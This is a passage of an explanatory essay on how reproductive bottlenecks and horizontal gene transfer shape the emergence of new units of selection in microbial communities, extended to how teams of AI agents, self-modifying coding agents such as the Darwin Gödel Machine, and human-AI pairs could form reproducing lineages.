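Smith and colleagues then let the preferred founder number evolve, in runs of 2.5 million generations. Two states coexisted, one with many founders and one with few. The change from many to few rarely began, but once it did, it finished quickly.

Smith and colleagues compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a small crystal happens to form and ice spreads from it. Liquid and ice can also exist side by side. In the model, the transition changes where the community keeps its information. With many founders, only the community as a whole has the full set of ten functions, spread over many cells. After the change, most cells hold the full set, and each new community receives it through one or a few cells.

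The paper calls these narrow points self-reinforcing information bottlenecks, and the arithmetic above suggests why they reinforce themselves. When communities have few founders, those that start from incomplete cells die. The survivors consist mostly of complete cells, and a few such cells can safely found a new community. When communities have many founders, incomplete cells survive with the help of their neighbours. Functions then scatter across cells, and a community started by only a few of them soon dies. Both small and large numbers of founders therefore tend to persist.

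The rule that the first cell drawn sets the founder number probably matters here. If that cell prefers a single founder, it becomes the only founder, so its preference survives only if the cell is complete. The preference and the full set of functions then pass to the next generation together. In a scattered population, the program rarely draws a cell that is both complete and prefers a very small number of founders. Once such a cell has founded a community, most of that community's cells share both traits. If the line then doubled every generation, it could fill all 100 places in seven of the run's 2.5 million generations.

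Whether the line spreads depends on how badly the other communities are doing. Even a community of mostly complete cells would do better on the next viability test with more than one founder. Two founders from the 67% community would include at least one complete cell about 85% of the time, and two incomplete founders might still have all ten functions between them. The second founder therefore helps the new community survive, but it also lets in an incomplete cell's descendants, so fewer of the cells available as founders in the next generation will be complete. Smith and colleagues likewise attribute such transitions to competing selective forces at different levels of organisation.

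In their poster on the model, *Evolution of multicellularity*, Guttenberg, Laneuville and colleagues describe the transition as feasible without gene transfer but say that transfer drastically reduces the fitness barrier. This fits the model's rules. Transfer can restore functions that a cell has lost. Without it, a single-founder line has to begin from a cell that has never lost a function and whose ancestors never lost one.

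The poster says that the model captures the evolution of development, along with the single-cell bottleneck. A community that regrows from one cell develops in a minimal sense, but most of its cells carry all ten functions, and the viability test doesn't reward specialising. The model doesn't explain how animal cells with the same genes evolved to take on different jobs.

### The error threshold

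The mutation rate limits how long complete cells can last, even with a narrow bottleneck. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen described such a limit for self-copying molecules, which is now called the error threshold. Suppose a molecule has L units, and each copying gets any one unit wrong with probability m. A copy is then free of errors with probability (1 − m)^L. If the correct version makes s copies for every copy that a faulty version makes, it can persist only if

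s(1 − m)^L > 1, or roughly L < ln(s)/m.

With a longer molecule or a higher error rate, copying destroys correct versions faster than selection can replace them. If s is about 2.7, ln(s) is 1, and an error rate of 1% allows about 100 units. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives the same limit and notes that it once looked severe, because 100 units of RNA can encode a protein of only about 33 amino acids, very small for an enzyme.

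In Smith and colleagues' model, complete cells multiply no faster than incomplete ones within a community. This means s is exactly 1 and its logarithm is zero, so selection within the community can't maintain complete cells at any mutation rate above zero. Even ten functions with a 1% loss rate each are over the limit, although complete cells would need to multiply only about 11% faster to maintain them (1/0.904 is 1.106). Only selection between communities can maintain complete cells, and it is effective only when there are few founders, because otherwise incomplete cells don't cause their communities to fail.

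For communities with one founder, the threshold depends on how many new communities each surviving one can start. At a loss rate of 1%, about 67% of new communities have a complete founder, so each survivor has to start at least 1.5 new ones on average to keep the line going. At 2%, the share of complete cells falls to 46% and each survivor has to start 2.2. At 5%, the figures are 18% and 5.7. Adding functions also lowers the share of complete cells, to about 18% with 50 functions and a loss rate of 1%.

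These figures are much worse than the 11% suggests because errors build up as the community grows. By the time one cell has become 100, the average cell is about four copyings away from the founder, and each copying can lose functions. A larger community would need more rounds of copying, so a smaller share of its cells would be complete.

A community founded by a single incomplete cell dies. Researchers have disagreed about whether an error threshold exists when mutants are lethal, but *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* derives one for that case. The single-founder line has a threshold because, although failed communities don't compete with it, each one is a failed attempt at reproduction, and the line dies out if too many attempts fail.

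Groups of separate genes face a related limit. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* discusses early cells whose genes were loose molecules, each passed at random to one daughter cell or the other. Having several copies of each gene makes it more likely that both daughters receive one, but according to the paper, it is still hard to imagine such a cell keeping more than a handful of kinds of gene. When a community founds new ones from randomly drawn cells, functions can be lost in the same way.

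### What if incomplete cells grew faster?

Smith and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that losing a function doesn't speed up a cell's growth. This is often false. The *Pseudomonas* cells that stopped making glue, for instance, saved resources and spread through their mats. If incomplete cells multiplied faster, complete cells would disappear sooner from communities with many founders and would make up less than 67% of a community that started from one complete cell.

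*Selection for Replicases in Protocells* makes the same assumption, and its results show how much the assumption matters. In its model, some molecules inside a simple cell copy RNA, and mutation turns some of them into versions that can't. These faulty versions have no advantage in multiplying, so they can take over a cell only through mutation and luck. In models with cheats, cooperation is usually harder to maintain in larger groups, which are more likely to produce a cheat that then takes over. In this model, larger cells generally help because they are more likely to keep functional molecules together. Similarly, having many founders helps Smith and colleagues' communities in the short run by keeping different functions together.

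When the parts of a group do compete, the whole group can die. Koonin (2026), in *The first major transition*, simulates early cells that contain helpful genetic elements and parasites. The parasites use the helpful elements' copying machinery and give the cell nothing. When elements could copy themselves many times per cell division, the parasites multiplied rapidly and used up resources that the cells needed to divide. The cells containing genetic elements died out, including those with helpful ones, and empty cells took over. When copying happened once per division, the cells with genetic elements won and eventually contained only helpful ones. Random division helped by producing some cells without parasites. Nothing like the first outcome occurs in Smith and colleagues' model, because its cells don't gain by multiplying at the community's expense.

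Groups can sometimes overcome scattering despite such competition. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues, 2020) simulates early cells that need several kinds of gene and die if any is missing. The genes begin as separate molecules, and random division leaves some daughter cells without a full set, a disadvantage called the assortment load. Genes can also join into chromosomes. A daughter cell that inherits one chromosome with a full set has every gene it needs, which is the same advantage a complete cell has in Smith and colleagues' model. But a chromosome of three genes takes three times as long to copy as a single gene, so single genes outcompete it inside the cell.

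Chromosomes spread anyway in every case the researchers examined. In a run with three essential genes, chromosomes with one copy of each held about half of all the genes at the end, and chromosomes with two copies of each held another 21%. In runs where chromosomes could not break, pairs of genes spread first, and sets of three then replaced them. Linking the genes also raised the number of different genes a cell could maintain. In that model, competition inside the group made the change harder but didn't prevent it. The result doesn't necessarily apply to communities of cells, where the equivalent of joining two genes is for one cell to acquire another's functions.

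In Ryan's model the obstacle was cheating, and having fewer founders helped to overcome it. In a scattered community, having fewer founders immediately lowers survival, and there are no cheats whose removal would compensate.

An experimenter could tell the two obstacles apart by starting new groups from random single cells. If cheating is the problem, groups started by cooperators should do well and groups started by cheats should do badly. If scattering is the problem, nearly all the groups should fail, and mixing cells from the failed groups before they die should rescue them.

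### Other assumptions

Communities in the model regrow to 100 cells before they face the viability test, so a community that starts from one cell has no disadvantage from being small. As in Ryan's model, this makes narrow founding look easier than it would be in nature. The test also kills any community that is missing a function. If a missing function only slowed a community down, intermediate founder numbers would be less harmful and the barrier lower, but selection would also remove incomplete cells more slowly.

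The loss rate in the fixed-founder runs is far higher than the rate at which living cells usually lose a given gene. At a lower rate, scattering would take many more generations, and single founders would be more reliable because more of a community's cells would stay complete.

Finally, the model treats every gene loss as permanent unless transfer reverses it, though in nature a later mutation sometimes restores a gene. Takeuchi and colleagues also leave out helpful mutations, reasoning that they are probably rare in well-adapted genomes. If restoring mutations were common, complete cells would occasionally reappear even without transfer, and a scattered community would not be stuck that way permanently.

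Transfer in the model also happens only within a community. It can bring functions scattered among neighbouring cells together in one cell, but it can't restore a function that the whole community has lost. Each community's survival therefore depends on the functions its own founders brought, which preserves the differences between communities that selection acts on.

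## When gene transfer helps a new unit form and when it prevents one

Cells in Smith and colleagues' model take genes only from their own community, while real bacteria also take them from other communities and other species. Whether gene transfer helps a group become a unit of selection depends on where the genes come from, what they do, and how far the group has already changed.

### Transfer within a group

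In Smith and colleagues' model, a cell copies its neighbour's missing functions as readily as its working ones, so transfer shuffles functions between cells without raising the number in a community on average. Suppose half the cells in a community have functions one to five and the other half have six to ten, so no cell has all ten. If transfer shuffles the functions thoroughly, each cell has an even chance of carrying each function, and about one cell in 1,024 has all ten. A hundred such communities would contain about ten of these complete cells, any of which could found a new community alone.

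In one of the runs that switched between many founders and few, transfer was ten times as frequent as gene loss. This is plausible for bacteria, since *Cooperative antibiotic resistance in bacteria* reports that gene exchange, even across species, can be more frequent than spontaneous mutation. But Dimitriu, Marchant and colleagues (2019), in *Bacteria from natural populations transfer plasmids mostly towards their kin*, found that the ability of wild bacteria to donate and receive two plasmids varied by more than five orders of magnitude. (A plasmid is a piece of DNA that copies itself separately from the cell's chromosome and can often pass to other cells.) Transfer went mostly to members of the same clone. These cells start with the same genes, so transfer between them can replace what one has lost but seldom brings in anything new.

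Transfer within a group can also raise relatedness at the transferred gene. *Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?* (Scott, West and colleagues, 2023) models groups that grow from a fixed number of unrelated founders. After growth, each cell meets one partner, and a cell without a plasmid may receive a copy of its partner's. With six founders, relatedness at genes on the chromosome is 1/6, or 17%.

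Suppose a plasmid is so rare that no group has more than one founder carrying it. In a group with one such founder, a sixth of the cells carry the plasmid before transfer. If 60% of possible transfers succeed, each of the other cells has a 10% chance of getting it. The carriers' share then rises to 25%, as does relatedness at the plasmid's genes. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, Hamilton's rule requires relatedness above 20%, so a gene for cooperation would spread on the plasmid but not on the chromosome.

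This advantage shrinks as the plasmid spreads. A cell that already has a plasmid usually can't keep a second one of the same type, so fewer and fewer cells can receive it. Once every cell has a plasmid of that type, relatedness at the plasmid's genes is back to 17%.

### Transfer between groups

Genes that arrive from other groups make the groups more alike. The geneticist Sewall Wright calculated the size of this effect for a set of "islands" that exchange migrants. Suppose each group has N cells, and in each generation M of them are newcomers from the other groups. For a gene that doesn't affect survival or reproduction, the share of variation that lies between groups settles at:

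F = 1/(1 + 2M)

F is also the chance that two cells in a group match because they inherited the gene from a recent common ancestor in that group. In each generation, a pair that doesn't match has about a 1/N chance of coming from the same parent cell, which makes it match. A matching pair stops matching if either cell is a newcomer, which has about a 2M/N chance of happening. The two effects balance when (1 − F)/N equals 2MF/N, and solving for F gives Wright's result.

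| Migrants per generation (M) | Variation between groups | Number of unrelated founders with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 33% | 3 |
| 2 | 20% | 5 |
| 10 | 5% | 21 |

Group size cancels out, so one migrant per generation has the same effect in a group of a million cells as in a group of a hundred. The last column uses the earlier result that k unrelated founders leave 1/k of the variation between groups. Cooperation in the earlier example, which needed fewer than five founders, would need fewer than two migrants per generation.

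Gene transfer acts like the migration of one gene at a time. If a cell replaces its own version of a gene with one from another group, the cell counts as a migrant for that gene only. M can therefore be close to zero for most of a group's genes and very high for a gene on a plasmid that spreads easily. Selection between groups could then shape the traits that depend on the rarely transferred genes while having almost no effect on those that depend on the plasmid.

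Wright's formula assumes that newcomers come equally from all the other groups. If they come mostly from similar groups nearby, they reduce the differences between groups less. A little transfer from outside may also do more good than harm. At M = 0.1, a group receives an outside copy of a gene about once in ten generations, and 83% of the variation still lies between groups. The outside copy might replace one that the whole group has lost.

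### Plasmids that carry genes for cooperation

In 2014, Tatiana Dimitriu and colleagues used engineered bacteria to test whether gene transfer favours cooperation. They combined *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* genes for making a public good (a secreted substance that helps all nearby cells) with the transfer system of an *Escherichia coli* plasmid, so that they could control production and transfer separately. Most cells started without a plasmid, and fluorescent markers showed where the plasmids went.

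*Mobile genetic elements are involved in bacterial sociality* (Dimitriu, Misevic and colleagues, 2015) reports that in a single well-mixed population, transfer largely made up for the disadvantage of production when only the producers' plasmid could move. When a non-producing version could move too, producers declined even more than they did without any transfer.

The researchers then used two separate populations that started with different shares of producers, and let both versions of the plasmid move between cells. The producers' share didn't rise within either population. But transfer widened the difference in growth between the populations, and producers did better overall than without transfer.

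An invented example shows how this can happen. Populations A and B have 100 cells each, and ten cells in each carry a plasmid. Nine of the ten plasmids in A are the producing kind, compared with one of the ten in B. Plasmids then transfer to another 40 cells in each population before the cells reproduce. Each cell leaves 1 + 2p descendants, where p is the share of cells in its population that carry a producing plasmid, except that those producers each leave 0.1 fewer.

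| | No transfer | Transfer within each population | Transfer from a shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers in A | 9 | 45 | 29 |
| Producers in B | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| Descendants per non-producer in A | 1.18 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Descendants per non-producer in B | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Producing plasmids as a share of all plasmids, before reproduction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same share afterwards | 51% | 59% | 49% |

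Transfer within each population spreads whichever plasmid is already common there, so A becomes much more productive than B. Transfer from a shared pool adds the same mixture to both, so A still has only eight more producers than B, while production burdens many more cells. In Dimitriu and colleagues' simulations, plasmids also spread when transfer occurred between populations instead of within them, but transfer no longer affected relatedness or cooperation.

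The experiment's transfer rate was towards the high end of the natural range, and the abundance of cells without plasmids favoured transfer. But making the public good probably reduced these bacteria's fitness more than it would in nature. Dimitriu and colleagues expect the strongest effect when a few carriers repeatedly meet populations without the plasmid, as when a pathogen infects new hosts. They also compare transfer to teaching within human groups, and this comparison could extend to AI models copying from one another.

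*Bacterial cooperation through horizontal gene transfer* (Lee, Eldakar and colleagues, 2022) goes further and proposes that transfer enforces cooperation. A cell that loses a gene for a public good becomes a cheat, but a neighbour can pass the gene back. The paper connects this to the Black Queen hypothesis, in which selection favours losing a function that uses a cell's resources but benefits its neighbours, as long as some cells keep it. Selection would then scatter functions through a community, whereas in Smith and colleagues' model they scatter by chance. Transfer could slow the scattering caused by selection by restoring lost genes.

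Scott and colleagues object that a plasmid can lose its gene for cooperation and still infect other cells just as fast. They also point out that infection would spread any trait, such as being coloured red, so it can't explain why genes for cooperation in particular should be on plasmids. Mc Ginty, Rankin and Brown (2011), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer and The Evolution of Bacterial Cooperation*, had already found the first problem when they added a non-cooperative plasmid to a model and cheating returned among the plasmids.

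In Scott and colleagues' model, plasmids end up either rare and cooperative or common and uncooperative. If cells often lose their plasmids, the plasmids stay rare, but there are always cells to infect, which keeps relatedness high. If cells seldom lose them, plasmids become common but relatedness falls. Plasmid-dependent cooperation is never high, and it peaks when transfer is fast, plasmid loss is moderate and groups have few founders.

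An experiment with *Salmonella* also suggests that transfer can't replace a bottleneck. In *Impact of horizontal gene transfer on emergence and stability of cooperative virulence*, Bakkeren, Gül and colleagues (2022) studied bacteria that carried a gene controlling virulence on a plasmid that could move between cells. Virulence is a cooperative trait in this species. According to Scott and colleagues, being on the plasmid helped the trait invade, but the trait was stable only with strong bottlenecks.

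Genome surveys conflict on whether cooperative genes are unusually common on plasmids. Lee and colleagues cite a survey of 5,397 bacterial genomes that found more genes for secreted proteins on plasmids than expected. Scott and colleagues cite a comparison of 51 species that found such genes no more likely to be on plasmids than on chromosomes, and no more likely to be on more mobile plasmids than on less mobile ones. Lee and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting evidence by suggesting that transfer may help cooperation appear locally for a while without maintaining it across a species.

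### Mobile genes that harm their hosts

Lopez, Donia and Wingreen (2021) show in *Modeling the ecology of parasitic plasmids* that a plasmid that slows its host's growth and provides no benefit can invade if it infects new cells fast enough to make up for the slower growth and for the daughter cells that fail to inherit it.

In Lopez and colleagues' model of a single well-mixed population, nothing stops more plasmids from invading after the first. Suppose every cell already has one plasmid that slows growth by 5%, and a second plasmid with the same effect arrives. Its carriers grow 5% more slowly than their competitors, the same disadvantage the first plasmid had, so it can invade too. Cells with 20 such plasmids grow at only 36% of their original rate. The researchers call this a tragedy of the commons, in which each plasmid uses part of the cell's resources and together they can ruin the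 cell.

Competition between populations can prevent this if plasmids rarely cross from one population to another. In a second model, populations live in separate places and compete to occupy them. Populations with many plasmids grow poorly, and those with fewer tend to replace them. If plasmids crossed freely, every population would soon carry the same burden, so none would have much advantage over the others.

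Lopez and colleagues compared the second model with 17,725 complete bacterial genomes. The model best matched the number of plasmids per genome when each plasmid after the first added almost no burden on the host. But it fits equally well if existing plasmids make it easier for new ones to invade, so the match doesn't establish how plasmids affect each other. The researchers also checked whether CRISPR-Cas, a bacterial defence system, was keeping plasmids out. Genomes with genes for this system had about as many plasmids as genomes without them.

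Some selfish elements help the cell that carries them. MIT Department of Biology's *“Selfish” genes* describes the mobile element ICEBs1, whose gene *devI* makes its host fitter by changing how the host forms biofilms and spores. The department describes this as cheating. In such a case, selection among cells would favour the element even if the biofilm as a whole did worse.

### Woese's Darwinian threshold

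The microbiologist Carl Woese argued that distinct lineages could appear only after gene transfer declined. According to *Carl Woese: Still ahead of our time*, he introduced the term "Darwinian threshold" in 2002 for the point when inheritance from parent to offspring overtook transfer between cells. Before that point, in this account, the ancestors of modern cells were loosely built and could exchange parts without much damage. *Darwin's goldmine is still open* explains that new traits would have spread almost at once to every organism, so the organisms would have been too similar to compete and no stable lineages would have formed.

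Woese did not specify what physical change caused the decline in gene transfer. *Emergence of life* suggests that early membranes became more stable, which reduced transfer, and that cells began to coordinate growing their membranes with copying their DNA.

Useful features could have evolved before the threshold. *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells* simulates simple cells that acquire parts of the genetic code from one another but never from a parent. The simulated cells still arrived at a nearly universal code that limited the effects of errors. A pool of cells can therefore improve even if no cell or group in it reproduces as a unit.

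But a simulation can't show that early life worked this way. *Darwin's goldmine is still open* objects that biologists could reconstruct the history of microbes despite gene transfer, as Woese's own earlier research had shown. In Wright's formula, the variation between groups also rises smoothly as M falls, which gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold. A sudden change would need some further cause, such as a feedback in which genes from other cells became less useful as the cells grew more different.

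Woese's proposal is compatible with Smith and colleagues' finding that transfer helps a new kind of individual form, because the two concern transfer across different boundaries. In Woese's early world, genes moved among all organisms, so M was very high for nearly every gene and no lineage could keep an advantage. In the simulation, genes never leave a community, so the communities stay separate lineages.

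Even transfer within a community has little effect once single founders are common. In a community that grew from one complete cell at a loss rate of 1%, about 96% of the cells have any given function and about 67% have all ten. Thoroughly shuffling the functions would leave about 66% of the cells complete (0.96 to the tenth power), because the cells were already nearly all alike.

Transfer from outside could do much more damage at this stage. Incoming genes erode the differences between communities that the new unit depends on, and parasitic plasmids can arrive along with useful genes. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* adds that a gene inherited from a parent has already worked in that parent, whereas a gene from another cell may be useless or harmful. Cells that are losing genes quickly might still benefit from transfer, because an incoming gene has a good chance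 of replacing one they lack. That chance is smaller when nearly every cell has a full set of genes, but the risk of receiving a parasite is the same.

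## What counts as reproduction for a group of AI agents

A team of AI agents can give rise to another team in several ways, whereas a film of bacteria can found another film only by sending out cells. An operator can save the team's design and launch it again, copy the whole running team with its memories, or have one agent write a prompt that sets up new agents. These routes differ in how much of the old team reaches the new one, which determines whether a reproductive bottleneck would have any effect.

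### When a new team is an offspring

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that a group becomes a unit of selection only if it leaves offspring groups that resemble it. A beehive leaves offspring hives, but human societies generally do not reproduce this way. One society may expand and replace another, which Rainey compares to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain. By the same standard, a team that grows from ten agents to a thousand has not reproduced.

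A group's surroundings can supply its means of reproducing, as happens with the films of bacteria that spread between reeds in a pond. Rainey calls this scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on red and green fluorescent bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of each color into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the communities, discarded the rest, and used samples of about 100 cells to start two new communities from each one chosen. The faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds when the researchers chose at random, but the mixture lasted when they chose the communities closest to an even mix.

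A program that breeds teams of agents is a scaffold of this kind. The experiment also shows a case where a single founder would be useless, because one cell would produce a community that was all red or all green. A sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed community usually contains between 40 and 60 red ones, so the new community starts out much like the old one. A single founding agent would also fail to reproduce a team that works well because it combines different models, unless that agent can set up the others.

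The wells also kept the communities separate. If two copies of a ten-agent team write to the same memory store, they are more like one team of twenty than a parent and its offspring.

### Five ways to start a new team

The last column of this table applies Rainey's requirement that teams descend from teams.

| Route | Copied material | Founders | Source of variation | Inheritance | What decides which copies continue | Team lineages? |
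|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaunching a saved design | Prompts, models, tools and wiring | Every role at once | Edits between launches | The design, without memories | Scores or user demand | Yes, if operators copy the copies |
| Copying a running team | The design, memories and unfinished work | Every agent at once | Later experience and edits | The design and what the team has learned | Whoever runs the computers | Yes, if operators copy the copies |
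| One agent spawning a team from a prompt | A written description | One agent | The prompt and how the model fills its gaps | Whatever the prompt specifies | The spawning agent or its user | Only if new teams spawn similar teams |
| Training a successor on a team's output | Records of the team's work | One new model | The choice of records and chance in training | Skills that show up in the records | The developer's tests | Only if the successor works as a team whose output trains the next |
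| An AI-staffed organisation opening another | Agents, records and routines | Anything from one agent to a full staff | Local staff, customers and edits | Mostly what the AI systems store | Profit or the owner | Only if branches give rise to similar branches |

EvoMAS, from Hu and colleagues, is a working example of the first route, because each team in its pool is a saved design that can become the parent of later ones. EvoMAS also stores summaries of which changes worked. When the language model alters a team, it receives up to three summaries from similar tasks, whichever teams they came from, so the lessons are shared across the whole population rather than passed down within each design's lineage.

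A group of AI agents can save a better design without reproducing. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Meta-Team, a system whose agents discuss a finished task and save tested changes to a reusable team design. If each version replaces the last, one team is learning. Selection between teams requires several versions, some of which leave more copies than others.

Copying a running team passes on whatever it has learned since launch, whereas animals mostly can't pass on learning through their genes. The original and the copy start out identical, so selection can't favor either one until different work or deliberate edits make them differ.

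An agent that sets up a team from a prompt most resembles a single founding cell. But a founding cell carries nearly all the information the new body inherits, while the prompt carries little, and most of the new team's ability comes from a base model that rival teams may also use. In Cao and colleagues' work on evolving teams, one supervisor agent stayed in place as teams came and went. It invented every role itself, using the task description and records of earlier teams. No team started another, so the teams were successive products of the supervisor rather than parents and offspring.

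A new model trained on a team's work can lack the team's rare skills. Suppose a team of ten agents uses some technique in one job out of 1,000, and a developer trains the new model on 500 randomly chosen jobs. There is a 61% chance (0.999^500) that none of those jobs uses the technique. Training also combines the work of all ten agents into one set of weights. Ten copies of the new model could form a team, but they would have the old roles only if the training or new prompts recreated them.

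Some new teams have no parent team. In *EVOCHAMBER* (2026), software picks three agents for each task from a pool that persists across tasks. It records how well pairs of agents work together and uses those records when forming later teams. A good combination can therefore recur, although no team has copied itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with real lineages, though the unit that reproduces is a single agent rather than a group. The system tests changes to its own code, unlike the Gödel machine it is named after, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was an improvement.

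It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choosing a parent. The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working children. Every agent has some chance.
2. Rewriting. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
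3. Testing. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
4. Archiving. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

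The underlying model stayed fixed throughout. The gains came from changes to the agents' code, such as adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task. These gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the first agent's code and 59.5% with the best agent's.

These agents meet Lewontin's three conditions. Their code differs, each child inherits its parent's code apart from the latest changes, and agents with higher scores have more chances to reproduce. However, the program is designed to weaken selection by favouring parents with few children. The researchers fixed the rules for choosing parents in advance, and the agents can't rewrite them.

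The archive makes it easier to cross a fitness barrier. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the agents created at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A community that fails the viability test in Smith and colleagues' simulation leaves no offspring, but a weak coding agent can still become a parent as long as it can edit code. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, bad changes made later improvement harder and the system performed worse.

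The boundary between one agent and a team isn't always sharp. One of the evolved features uses a second model to judge several attempted solutions and pick the best. Copying the code copies both the solver and the judge, so an agent with this feature is something like a small team that reproduces as a whole.

### Successors that evolve more than one part

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of several later extensions of the system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. This extension guides evolution with a measure of whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants).

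In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide each agent into a part that does the task and a part that rewrites both parts. Together they form one program, which the system copies as a whole. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The score for predicting whether conferences would accept papers rose from zero to 71.0%, although the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format.

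Each copy of the program contains one of each part, so neither part can outreproduce the other. But researchers can still separate the parts, which depend on each other less than an animal's parts do. When the team moved evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems, nearly all the benefit came from the part that does the rewriting.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) call the group the unit of evolution. In each round, their program picks two parents with high scores and unusual patterns of success. Each parent uses both parents' records to rewrite itself, producing two children. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents.

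But the children enter the archive separately, and the program picks the next two parents from the whole archive, whether or not they have ever been grouped together. A successful pair therefore can't reliably produce another pair like itself, so the method fails Rainey's requirement at the group level. It is closer to MLS1, in which groups affect how well their members reproduce but have no offspring of their own.

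### Copying a whole team exactly

Smith and colleagues describe a reproductive bottleneck as a way of repairing a population. The communities they describe need repair because each new one starts from a random draw of cells, and because cells lose functions as they multiply. Copying a saved team of AI agents involves no random draw and no loss of function.

Suppose a team has ten agents, and each holds a different skill file that the job requires. If an operator founded a new team as the simulation does, by drawing ten agents at random and allowing repeats, the new team would have all ten skills only 0.04% of the time. A copy of the saved team always has all ten, even a thousand generations later. Starting a team from fewer agents would only lose skills. No single agent has to hold all ten skills, so the fitness barrier never arises and there is no problem for a bottleneck to fix.

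Edits can still cause damage. If the changes made before each launch have a 1% chance of breaking each skill, about 10% of new teams will be defective. But the operator can discard those teams and return to the saved original. Muller's ratchet turns when the least-damaged members of a population die out, which can't happen while someone keeps a good copy of the original.

Copying teams exactly also shifts selection to the group, even without a bottleneck. Suppose two teams of ten agents each include some "checkers", which spend time checking their teammates' work and produce less themselves as a result. Team A has eight checkers and team B has two. If a breeder makes three copies of A and one of B, then 26 of the 40 new agents are checkers, and their share rises from 50% to 65%. The share stays at 80% in every copy of A and 20% in the copy of B. The change within each line of teams, Δq in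 the Price equation, is therefore zero, and selection between teams accounts for the entire 15-point rise.

When each group starts from ten unrelated cells, only a tenth of the variation is between groups, and cooperators become rarer within each group. Copying a whole group of AI agents exactly prevents that decline, even if all ten agents are different, because every agent is copied equally often. This holds only if nobody copies agents or their parts separately.

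A bottleneck would still spread new traits through a team better than exact copying. If every agent in a new team starts from one improved agent, they all have the improvement. When an operator copies a team exactly, an improved prompt stays with the one agent that had it unless someone gives it to the others.

### Handing on a summary

Copying is often less exact when agents have worked for a long time. They may have produced more notes than their successors can read at once, so the new team starts from summaries.

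Suppose a job requires ten findings, and each of ten agents knows all of them. For each agent in the next team, the system picks one old agent at random and summarises its notes. A summary keeps each finding 90% of the time. The new team can do the job if its members together know all ten findings. The table gives rough figures that ignore luck in which agents the system picks and the removal of teams that fail.

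| Handovers | Agents that know any given finding | Agents that know all ten | Teams that know all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | >99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.003% | 87% |
| 15 | 21% | <0.001% | 35% |
| 20 | 12% | <0.001% | 4% |

The same scattering happens in the simulation. After five handovers, the teams still work almost perfectly, but hardly any agent could brief a new team alone.

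The system could instead brief all ten new agents from one summary. Starting from an agent that knows all ten findings, the summary will be complete only 35% of the time (0.9^10), which is much worse at first. But a gap in the summary now affects the whole team, so a good test will reveal it. If the system writes ten summaries and tests a team with each, at least one summary will be complete about 99% of the time. Every agent in that team then knows all ten findings, so the next handover also starts from a complete agent.

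Teams briefed from many agents do no better than 35% after 15 handovers. By then no agent is likely to have a complete set of notes, so switching to a single agent's notes would fail. This is a fitness barrier like the one in the simulation.

In this example, loss alone isn't enough to give the bottleneck a lasting advantage. It has one only because the system also picks agents at random. If each old agent briefed its own replacement instead, no agent's notes would be left out by chance. Even a team in which only one agent knew each finding would succeed 35% of the time, as often as a team briefed from one complete agent.

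Unlike the simulated cells, agents can also escape this problem because one agent can read everyone's notes. In Cao and colleagues' log, the third, fourth and fifth teams all failed at the same difficult step. An agent then combined the teams' findings, including the fourth team's overlooked advice, into one plan, and a test of the step succeeded for the first time. The ninth team built the step into the program, and further tuning raised the program's score by 32%.

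The single plan acted as a kind of bottleneck because every later team had to read it. But everything was still on the disk, whereas a gene that every cell in a community has lost can return only from outside.

Leaving information out can be useful. One role the supervisor invented, the "Fresh-Eyes Agent", retried approaches that earlier teams had rejected, without those teams' preconceptions.

### People and AI as one lineage

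In the 2023 paper, Rainey applies the same requirement to combinations of people and AI by imagining a rule that every child must receive an AI device containing what the parents' devices have learned. People already reproduce, and the rule would make their devices reproduce with them. Each person-device pair would then descend from parent pairs, and selection could act on how well the person and device worked together.

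In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing dependence between humans and AI could produce one. Their main precedent is the eukaryotic cell.

But dependence alone doesn't give the combination offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three cases:

- **Central AI systems that developers keep updating.** These can change which people do well, but the combination of people and AI does not reproduce. This case fails the requirement, and Rainey places current language models roughly here.
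- **AI systems that reproduce and evolve by themselves.** If they became reliably tied to particular people, the partnerships could form lineages.
- **AI systems that pass from parents to children.** This meets the requirement if children inherit differences between their parents' systems. Rainey considers it the clearest candidate.

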